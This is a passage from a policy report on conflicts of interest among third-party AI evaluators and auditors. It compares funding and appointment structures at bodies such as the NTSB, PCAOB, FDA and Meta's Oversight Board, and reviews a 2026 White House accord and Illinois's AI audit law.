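Other sciences have clearer evidence. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. It also cites evidence that funding from drug companies is associated with results that favour them. Funders may have picked promising products to study, so selection could explain part of both findings.

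The closest measurement for AI comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of software that looks for fractures in scans. In the four industry-funded studies that reported the software's accuracy, it found 94% of fractures and cleared 86% of patients without one. In 11 studies without industry funding, the figures were 89% and 90%.

Suppose the software examined 100 patients with fractures and 100 without. At the rates in the funded studies, it would miss six fractures and raise 14 false alarms, for a total of 20 errors. At the unfunded rates, it would miss 11 and raise 10 false alarms, for a total of 21. These figures show no sign that funding made the products look better overall, although four studies are too few to rule it out. A company that cared mainly about missed fractures might prefer the funded result.

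### Recusal with five evaluators

Recusal works only if someone else can take the case. Suppose there are six frontier developers and five qualified evaluators, and each evaluator takes fees from four developers picked at random. Each evaluator then has a 2/3 chance of having a conflict with any given developer.

On average, about 1.7 evaluators (5 × 1/3) could assess Alder without a conflict. The probability that none could is (2/3)^5, or about 13%. The probability that only one could is about 33%, and in that case Alder would have no choice of evaluator and the public would have no second opinion.

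The chance that at least one of the six developers has no evaluator free of conflicts is higher, at about 64%. Specialisation also makes it harder to find an evaluator without conflicts. If only two of the five evaluators can test for biological weapons risks, the chance that both work for Alder is (2/3)^2, or 44%.

If evaluators took two clients each instead of four, the chance that Alder has no evaluator without a conflict would fall to (1/3)^5, or 0.4%. But each client would then provide half of an evaluator's fees instead of a quarter, so the evaluator would find it harder to offend either of them. In a market this small, a rule that reduces the number of conflicts can make the remaining ones more serious.

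Even an evaluator who takes no money from Alder may not be neutral. In the example where each evaluator has four clients, every evaluator free to assess Alder works for four of its five competitors.

### When everyone has a conflict

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict of interest may hear a case if every other judge has a conflict too. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes the usual summary, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". The standard example is a dispute over judges' pay. In one such dispute, *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal disqualification law did not bar federal judges from hearing the case, although all of them had a conflict. The American Bar Association extends the exception to emergencies, such as an urgent hearing when only one judge is available.

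Most courts rarely need the exception, because they can borrow judges. The chief justice can temporarily assign federal judges to other regions, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019). The Supreme Court cannot borrow judges, and in 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia gave this as a reason for staying on a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, with whom he had gone hunting.

AI evaluation could copy the courts' safeguards as well as their exception for necessity. Maine's code of judicial conduct, *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.11* (2015), requires a judge who stays on a case out of necessity to explain the conflict on the record, and to step aside if the case can later be transferred without a failure of justice. An evaluator with a conflict could publish what the developer pays it and hand over the work once another qualified organisation is available. Governments could also lend staff from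 their own institutes, much as courts lend judges.

The argument from necessity is weaker for AI evaluators than for courts. People who bring a dispute over pay may never get an answer if no judge hears it, whereas a developer can usually postpone a release until an independent evaluator is free to test the model, even if a few weeks' delay is expensive. Evaluators' conflicts also differ in size, so the lack of a perfectly independent evaluator does not justify accepting the one that earns most from the developer.

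### Fixed terms and who appoints

Kang and Shepherd favour a single long term for justices. The AI equivalent would be to appoint an evaluator to one developer for, say, three years, with guaranteed funding and access and no renewal. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next contract with that developer.

Unlike a retiring judge, who has no next campaign, an evaluation firm normally wants another client. If developers choose their own evaluators, a firm finishing three years at Alder will soon need one of Alder's competitors to hire it, and those competitors will have read its reports. Gujarat's old three-year limit on pollution auditors did not stop false readings. Fixed terms therefore remove much more of the bias if a third party makes every appointment.

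Individual testers may also hope for a job at the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods, which make people wait before joining a company they have assessed. The wait makes it less likely that a tester who does the developer a favour will be rewarded with a job, though a tester with a long career ahead may be willing to wait a year.

Selection would remain a problem even if all of this worked. Much of the link between money and votes remained among lame-duck justices, and Alder could still select an evaluator whose methods it likes, even if that evaluator needs no further work from Alder. Who appoints evaluators therefore matters as much as who pays them.

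Evaluators also choose whether to take the work. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. The 140 who would work for either side or the court supported the death penalty more than the 42 who refused all such work, scoring 3.33 against 2.69 on a nine-point scale. Researchers who think nobody should be building frontier models may similarly refuse to work inside a developer. Even an honest appointing body would then be choosing from a group that already leaned towards the industry.

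### An experiment that could settle the question

The forensic experiment is a good template. Researchers could take one model, plant 20 known faults in it, and give identical copies to testers with the same fee, deadline and instructions. They would randomly vary whether the developer or an independent fund pays, and whether the tester can win more work from that payer. These arrangements should be real, so that testers have something to lose. The results might look like these invented averages.

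| Faults reported, out of 20 | Developer pays | Independent fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| More work possible | 11 | 14 |
| No more work possible | 13 | 14 |

Here, testers who hope for more work from the developer report three fewer faults than those working for the fund. Ruling out future work leads testers to report two more faults, so the hope of another contract explains two of the three. The third reflects loyalty to the present client or something similar. The researchers know which faults are there, so they can also tell leniency from accuracy, which researchers studying judges cannot do.

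The researchers could measure the effect of selection by asking the developer beforehand which testers it would hire, then comparing those testers with the rest when all of them work for the fund. If the developer's preferred testers still report fewer faults, its choice of testers affects the results even when it isn't paying them. Some testers should also be free to design their own tests, since a study that fixes the tests would miss any bias in what testers choose to examine.

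Finding enough testers would be hard. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.85 standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 23 people in each. A gap of 0.5 takes about 64 per group, and four groups of that size would require much of a field with a few hundred full-time staff. Otzipka and Volbert had the same problem in another small profession. They planned for at least 206 participants, but many volunteers lacked the necessary knowledge, so they ran a less sensitive study. Each tester could instead assess several models under different payers, so that the study could compare each person's own assessments.

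Testers who know they are in a study of bias will probably try harder than usual to be impartial. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing proficiency tests into evaluators' routine work without revealing which cases are tests. Evaluators could agree to this in advance and later receive the faulty model as an ordinary assignment. The researchers could build it from an open-weight model without any developer's permission, but they would need a developer willing to act as the paying client and let them publish the results.

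## Which funding structures have protected bodies that judge an industry?

Five American bodies that judge an industry each get their money from a different source. The Health Effects Institute, funded jointly by the government and vehicle makers, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded by a compulsory fee, have the best evidence for their findings. A compulsory fee worked less well for drug reviewers, because drug companies help to negotiate the deadlines that come with it. Federal crash investigators have an excellent reputation, but nobody routinely checks how often they are right. Meta's Oversight Board criticises Meta in public, but Meta decides whether to keep funding it.

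A body can earn trust without being accurate, as investors in highly rated mortgage bundles discovered in the financial crisis.

### Crash investigators and public money

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated the two in 1974. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so the FAA's mistakes can contribute to a crash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, full independence allows the NTSB to judge the department's regulation and oversight without bias.

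Taxpayers fund the NTSB, which requested $145 million for its operations in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Airlines and manufacturers don't pay for investigations, so they can't threaten to stop paying. They also can't keep investigators out, because the NTSB has legal powers to enter a crash site, examine the wreckage and subpoena documents and witnesses. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's permission to see each set of transcripts.

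The NTSB still needs help from manufacturers, since few outsiders know a particular engine as well as the people who built it. It gets this help through an arrangement called the party system, which the NTSB's *The Party System* describes:

1. The NTSB chooses which organisations may join an investigation as parties. Only the FAA takes part by right.
2. Each party sends technical experts, who report to the NTSB. It may not send lawyers.
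3. The experts help to gather facts, and the parties check the resulting factual reports for errors.
4. NTSB staff analyse the facts and write the final report without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings.

The NTSB can expel a party that withholds information, but only if it finds out. After TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, investigators suspected that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited. Boeing, which had built the aircraft and was a party to the investigation, said it had no studies proving or disproving this theory, but it had studied the same problem in military versions of the plane.

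The NTSB then commissioned a review from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, "despite inherent conflicts of interest". It also warned that shortages of training, equipment and facilities threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. The shortages and the conflicts of interest are connected, because an agency short of expertise has to rely more on the manufacturer's. Some experts quoted by the Congressional Research Service would prefer the NTSB to get more of its help from government laboratories and universities.

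Another rule bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in suits for damages, but allows investigators' factual reports (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). If a family sues a manufacturer over a cracked fan blade, their lawyers can show the jury the investigators' measurements of the crack, but not the NTSB's conclusion that it caused the crash. According to an earlier edition of the regulations, Congress wanted to keep the Board "free of the entanglement of such suits".

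This rule gives manufacturers less reason to fight over the NTSB's conclusions, but they still have a reason to hide damaging facts because juries can see the factual reports. The rule therefore protects the NTSB's analysis more than its collection of evidence, which is where the TWA investigation had problems.

By September 2025 the NTSB had made 15,682 safety recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients. It cannot order anyone to follow them, but many safety features began as its recommendations, which it attributes to its "reputation for objectivity and thoroughness". Widespread adoption shows that people trust the NTSB, though it doesn't show whether the findings are correct, because a manufacturer can adopt a recommendation that addresses the wrong cause. No second team routinely reinvestigates crashes to check the findings, the way Gujarat's engineering colleges re-measured pollution.

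The party system offers some indirect reassurance because an airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union may all join the same investigation, and each has a reason to notice factual errors that favour the others. This checking works less well when only one party has the relevant document.

Public money protects the NTSB from industry but leaves it exposed to politicians. In 2025 President Trump fired Alvin Brown, a Democratic member of its five-person board. The Senate filled his seat in February 2026 by a vote of 50–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). The new member, John DeLeeuw, was an executive at American Airlines, which owns PSA Airlines. In January 2025 a PSA jet collided with an Army helicopter over Washington, killing everyone on both aircraft, and the crash became one of the NTSB's most important cases.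 DeLeeuw is also a pilot, so he brings knowledge that an investigating board needs.

In March, Trump fired a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, leaving the board short-staffed with more than 1,000 investigations open (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). The White House cited reports that he drank on the job and harassed staff. Inman denied them (PBS, 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). Misconduct would justify removing a member, but the president's power to dismiss members creates a conflict of interest whatever happened in this case, because he is also responsible for the FAA and the Army, which the NTSB sometimes has to criticise.

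Politicians can also cut off funding. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* reports that the president proposed eliminating funding for the board, which investigates chemical accidents and likewise makes recommendations.

### An inspector for auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress let listed companies keep paying their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows the PCAOB to charge a compulsory fee to listed companies and to brokers and dealers. For 2026 the fee totals $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026).

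A listed company's share of the fee depends on its market value, so it can't pay less by hiring a lenient auditor. The auditor, in turn, can't switch to a more forgiving inspector. The auditor still has the usual motive to please its client, but the arrangement adds a reason to resist that motive, because an inspector may later examine the audit.

The number of faults that inspectors find is weak evidence of whether this works, because inspectors concentrate on audits they expect to be risky and may be stricter one year than the next. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux offers better evidence. Some foreign governments had stopped the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors, even those with clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect.

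Auditors who were open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of managed profits. Countries that blocked inspections may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment. However, it measures what auditors actually reported, and all three differences suggest stricter audits.

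Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied how investors reacted to PCAOB inspections, which began at different times for different auditors and companies. Investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once the inspections covered its audit, apparently because they found the accounts more believable. This is evidence that the PCAOB increased trust, whereas Lamoreaux's results are closer to evidence that the audits themselves improved.

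The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports, but the law requires it to withhold criticism of an audit firm's quality control system unless the firm fails to fix the problem within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but a company choosing an auditor may never learn that the firm had them.

The compulsory fee protects the PCAOB from the companies that pay it, but not from Congress or the SEC, which appoints its board and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ended the fee and moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC. Bramwell's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee* explains that the provision failed because of a procedural ruling by the Senate official who interprets the chamber's rules.

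That July, PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC then appointed a new board and approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reported that staff would fall from 864 to 817. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes Atkins calling the SEC's oversight "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the PCAOB has over audit firms.

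Atkins has a point, since nobody elects the PCAOB and companies cannot refuse to pay it. The cuts also reduced its chair's pay by 52%, which still left about $323,000, and the PCAOB can lose 5% of its staff and still inspect auditors. The larger threat to its independence is that an SEC chairman who dislikes its work can replace its leaders.

### Funders who want different answers

In 1993 Harvard researchers published the Six Cities study, which found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other risks. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data, also linked airborne fine particles to early death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on this research to set fine-particle limits that could impose large costs on industry. According to Inside Climate News, groups allied with the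 fossil fuel and tobacco industries tried to discredit the science. Critics also objected that outsiders could not inspect the data, which included confidential health records.

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit, organised the independent reanalysis that the EPA, industry and non-governmental organisations had all called for. The EPA and the world's vehicle makers have jointly funded the Institute since 1980, each normally paying half of its core budget. One of its committees chooses the research, and a second committee that has no part in that choice reviews the results.

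A team led by Daniel Krewski reanalyzed the studies in two stages, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society*. The team first compared a sample of the data with the original records and repeated the original calculations. It then tested whether the results held under different statistical models and assumptions.

In the Six Cities data, the audit found errors about exposure to dust in 14 of 249 questionnaires and about exposure to fumes in 15. It also found two wrong dates of death and two wrong causes of death among 250 people. The mistakes about deaths were too few to explain the result, and the team reproduced the original findings. The second stage complicated those findings, because the link between particles and deaths was stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was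 also associated with deaths.

Vehicle makers paid for half of the reanalysis and would have gained if it had found the original studies wrong, so their money evidently did not decide the result. But the EPA paid the other half and had based its rules on those studies, so the reanalysis could have favoured the EPA. Checking the data against original records and listing the errors gave some protection against this. The best later evidence comes from a 2017 Harvard study of Medicare records, a much larger and more public dataset, described in Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. The study found that fine particles raised death rates even at concentrations below the legal limit.

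The 2017 researchers also worked at Harvard, though they had not written the original study. Despite that connection, this is the strongest evidence that any of the five bodies produced accurate findings. It covers only one of the Institute's projects, which people remember partly because it succeeded.

Both sides had agreed on who should check the science, but not everyone stopped arguing about it. Scott Pruitt, who headed the EPA in 2017, renewed the complaint about "secret science". Coal companies and others facing tighter limits may have felt less bound by the Institute's conclusions than the vehicle makers did, because they had not funded it.

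Pruitt's position also exposed a weakness in joint funding, which protects the Institute only while its funders want different answers. An EPA led by someone who doubts the case for strict limits may want the same answer as the vehicle makers, even though each still pays half. The EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2015-2020)* grant came to $25 million over five years, so the agency could do the Institute a lot of damage by declining to renew it.

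### Drug companies' fees and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new drugs. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid it a fee to review each application. The fee goes into a common fund and doesn't depend on the FDA's decision, and a company that dislikes the decision can't take its drug to another American regulator. The arrangement looks safer on these points than an audit that the client pays for.

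But in return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide 90% of applications for new drugs within a set time, which by 2008 was ten months for most drugs and six for those with priority. It renegotiates these terms with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees, and the current arrangement expires in September 2027. The companies therefore have a lot of influence over the conditions in which reviewers work, though they have no say over individual decisions.

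Patients gained from the fees, which paid for more reviewers and came with deadlines for their work. A useful drug that arrives sooner can save lives, and average review times fell by 14 months, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined how review deadlines affected drug safety. They found that many approvals came just before the deadline. Relias Media's *News Briefs* reported that these drugs had a four- to fivefold higher rate of later withdrawal or serious safety warnings than drugs approved earlier or after the deadline. The drugs approved just before the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

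It seems likely that reviewers with unanswered questions had to choose between approving a drug on time and missing the deadline, and that those who missed it used the extra weeks to find problems or write better warnings. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and be more likely to cause trouble later, but that can't fully explain the pattern. If it did, drugs that missed the deadline should have done at least as badly as the others, because they took longest to review, but they did better.

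The FDA can meet the deadline without approving a drug, by refusing it or asking for more evidence. But it has to give reasons for a refusal, and a reviewer who is uneasy about a few heart attacks may not have those reasons ready in the tenth month.

The FDA disputed the study, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because few drugs are ever withdrawn and a handful of cases can change the ratio a great deal. But in 2012, a further analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more approvals just before deadlines and more safety problems among the drugs approved then.

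None of this shows that the fees themselves made the FDA lenient, because the study compared drugs that differed only in timing. All were reviewed under the same law, and all their makers had paid the fees. Carpenter and his colleagues therefore did not recommend abolishing the fees. They thought the FDA could work just as efficiently by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" (quoted in Psychiatric Times). Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that stable growth in the FDA's resources might make drugs safer.

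The same pressure could affect any evaluator working to a developer's release date. Irregular has 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests, which would be a short deadline even if an independent fund paid for the tests.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to rule on disputes about what people may post. The Board's members, who include academics and former politicians, began work in 2020. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts but can reject their recommendations on its policies.

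Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust instead of paying it directly. It put in $130 million at first and later promised another $150 million, which the trust can spend only on its stated purpose. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta cannot take the money back, so it can't cancel the Board's salaries in response to an embarrassing decision.

The same document leaves Meta a lot of control over the longer term:

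- Meta has no general duty to add money when the fund runs low.
- It appoints the trustees, who oversee the Board's budget and whose company contracts with its members.
- Near the end of a trustee's term, which is two years at first and then three, Meta can tell the trustee to resign without giving a reason.
- The trustees need Meta's consent to change the Board's charter, which defines its powers.

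Members of the Oversight Board have some distance from Meta, because Meta would have to go through the trustees to influence them. But the trustees know that Meta will decide whether they get another term. Like a judge's fixed term, the irrevocable trust provides security for a while but doesn't settle what happens afterwards.

The Board has often criticised Meta. In April 2025 it rebuked the company for "hastily" ending fact-checking in the United States and relaxing its rules on subjects such as immigration (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*). In October 2026 it criticised Meta for removing posts linked to the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests and to Brazil's election, and Meta blamed technical faults (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

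These criticisms show that the Board is willing to embarrass its funder. It's much harder to show that its rulings are right, since nobody can measure the correct decision about a political post. Even the share of rulings against Meta would be weak evidence of independence, because it depends on which appeals the Board picks. Users sent the Board about 558,000 appeals in 2024, and it issued 65 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,600 appeals. If it mostly picked appeals where Meta had obviously made a mistake, it would often rule against Meta even if it weren't especially independent.

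The Oversight Board's influence is easier to measure, although the headline figure overstates it. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that 74% have been implemented, are in progress or cover work Meta reports it was already doing. Published information demonstrated full implementation of only 60 and partial implementation of 47, together about a third of all recommendations.

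Meta can also weaken the Board without touching the trust, by referring fewer cases to it. Meta referred only eight in 2024. The Board could still choose cases from users' appeals, but it would have fewer chances to rule on Meta's hardest questions if Meta stopped referring them. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that referrals had slowed further. According to its sources, Meta had significantly cut the Board's funding that year, planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that.

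In May the Board announced that Meta had committed enough extra money to keep it running through 2028, but did not disclose the amount. Earlier figures are also unclear. Rooprai reports that in 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, while the Board's annual report mentions a contribution of $30 million. An outsider can't work out from this how many years the trust could fund the Board if Meta gave nothing more.

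In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, thanked Meta for its "leadership", as is normal in such announcements. The Board still criticised Meta sharply five months later, but by then it already had its funding for the next two years. Its independence will face a more revealing test in 2028 if it has to rule on something important to Meta while asking for more money.

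It might then try to leave. Platformer's sources mentioned a new organisation that would do similar work for other platforms. The trust's purpose has been broad enough to allow this since 2023, but the trustees would need Meta's consent to form a new company or move the money to another trust.

### The five bodies compared

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to each body and adds the best evidence on whether that body's judgments are correct.

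| | NTSB | PCAOB | Health Effects Institute | FDA drug review | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Listed companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | The EPA and vehicle makers | Drug companies, through compulsory fees, and taxpayers | Meta, through a trust |
| Who picks the judge? | The president and Senate | The SEC | The Institute | The FDA assigns its own reviewers | The trust, whose trustees Meta appoints |
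| Who can end the relationship? | Congress; the president has fired members | Congress; the SEC can replace the board | Either funder can withdraw | Congress renews the fees every five years | Meta can stop adding money |
| Who sets the scope and access? | The NTSB, with legal powers | The PCAOB, with legal powers | The Institute, with the data holders' agreement | The law and the FDA, within deadlines negotiated with industry | A charter that nobody can change without Meta's consent |
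| Who controls publication? | The NTSB | The PCAOB, except for some criticisms that firms put right | The Institute | The FDA, without trade secrets | The Board |
| Best evidence on its findings | Procedure and reputation | Stricter audits where it can inspect | An audit of the data, and similar results from new data | More safety problems after approvals just before deadlines | Willingness to criticise Meta; no measure of accuracy |

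The Health Effects Institute and the PCAOB are the clearest successes. The NTSB probably belongs with them, though the case for it depends more on how it works than on measured results. Comparing so few bodies can't show which features caused their success. All three are also well known and decades old, and an investigator that its industry or government shut down early on would be less likely to appear in such a list.

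A firm that dislikes a finding by the NTSB, the PCAOB or the Health Effects Institute can't cut off that body's funding. Airlines don't pay the NTSB, and no listed company can refuse the PCAOB's fee. A single vehicle maker could perhaps leave the Health Effects Institute, but the EPA and the other manufacturers would still fund it. The FDA has the same protection, so this protection isn't enough by itself. Meta's trust provides it only until the trust's money runs out.

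The firms also don't choose who examines them. This separates the three bodies from the Oversight Board, whose trustees Meta appoints, and from the AI evaluators whom developers invite in. The three bodies' weak point is the government's power over appointments, which has affected both the NTSB and the PCAOB since 2025. The Institute avoids some of this risk because it is a private organisation with two main funders, but it has no legal power to demand evidence. Its reanalysis went ahead because Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to share their data.

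Access to original evidence seems to matter as much as the source of funding. PCAOB inspectors read the audit files, the NTSB examines the wreckage, and Krewski's team re-examined the questionnaires. Public funding did not help the NTSB when Boeing withheld a study from it.

Finally, all three use the industry's money or knowledge without giving the industry a vote on the conclusions. Manufacturers help the NTSB establish facts but leave before the analysis. Vehicle makers fund the Health Effects Institute, but the institute's own committees review the science. Sarbanes-Oxley requires exactly two of the PCAOB's five board members to be current or former certified public accountants, so the board includes people who understand auditing but the profession cannot hold a majority.

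## What do current rules require of AI auditors' independence?

The main rules on AI audits all let the developer choose its own auditor. The White House accord of September 2026 promises "independent" auditors but doesn't define the word. Under an Illinois law, from 2028 an auditor and a developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. European law sets similar limits for auditors of the largest online platforms and requires each platform to change its auditor after ten years.

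### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers that each company promises to set up:

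1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks that they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The auditor reports to the board. The accord says the four layers will give the public confidence, but news accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no rule on who pays the auditor.

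The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

On 3 December the companies agreed to dates, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December and aim to have its board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December,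 even if it didn't receive the first report until 2028.

The order of the deadlines could also weaken auditors' independence. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they hire the auditors who are supposed to check those controls. Some companies may ask their new auditor to help write the standards. The auditor would then be checking its own work, which is one of the SEC's four warning signs for financial auditors.

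The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough that some companies may already have someone who qualifies. Anthropic could name Accenture, which it pays, or METR, which it doesn't, and the accord gives no reason to prefer either.

### Objections from firms that sell audits

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that, according to the article, sells the kind of service she discusses.

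She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers might take the report as approval of the whole system, even though the biggest risks fell outside the scope.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. The evidence is strongest for the independent checks, and comes from Gujarat's re-measured pollution readings and the PCAOB's inspections. But even with all four measures in place, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor. Desai has little reason to question that arrangement, because the business of Desai's firm, Schellman, depends on it.

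Desai also suggests accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial. This would help Schellman, which is already accredited, more than a young non-profit with better knowledge of frontier models. She acknowledges, however, that audit experience alone doesn't qualify anyone to assess every part of an AI system.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules for auditors. The summary of his article, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), openly acknowledges the commercial interest, saying that a credible market protects good auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly.

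That interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Competition can reward lenient auditors, as it did among garages that test car exhausts, so a careful auditor needs rules that bind its rivals too. It is less clear whether audit firms would support a rule that stopped clients from choosing their own auditors.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York already required developers to publish their safety plans, but neither requires an independent audit.

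The audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (including affiliates) that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the fullest account of how the Act defines independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. The audit report must also disclose any conflicts of interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, adds that the only financial interest allowed is payment for the service.

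The table applies this test to some invented auditors.

| The auditor… | Under the Illinois test |
|---|---|
| owns shares in the developer | Not allowed |
| gets a bonus if the developer passes | Not allowed |
| also sells the developer advice | Probably not allowed, because the audit fee is the only permitted tie |
| gets free use of the developer's models for its other research | Unclear |
| earns 80% of its income from auditing this developer | Apparently allowed |
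| hopes the developer will hire it again next year | Allowed |

The test deals well with shares and bonuses, which are easy to identify. It does much less about reliance on repeat business, which was a large part of the problem among Gujarat's pollution auditors and FINRA's arbitrators. The law firms' summaries mention no limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer or on how many years the auditor can serve. Without such limits, an auditor could examine the same developer every year from 2028 to 2048 and worry each time about losing the next contract.

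The fourth case in the table is unresolved and matters for non-profits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free credits to use models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AVERI endorsed the bill that became SB 315. If a regulator or court decided that credits were a financial interest, AVERI would have to give up the credits to audit these companies, while a commercial firm could still audit them for a multimillion-dollar fee.

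### The standard an Illinois auditor applies

The Act requires each large developer to write and publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover certain topics, such as the thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous and how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, but the developer sets the thresholds. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework.

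Suppose Alder, an AI developer, promises to delay releasing any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen, while its competitor Birch promises only to "consider further safeguards". If Birch releases such a model after one meeting about safeguards, an honest auditor could find that it complied. If Alder released the same model with strong safeguards but without a delay, the auditor might have to report a deviation. The stricter promise is easier to break, so the audit could make Alder look worse than Birch even if Alder's model was safer.

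Under the Illinois law, the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially" complied, which leaves room for leniency. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Frontier AI has no standards comparable to those that accountants have spent decades agreeing on. Bramwell (2026), in a column republished as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

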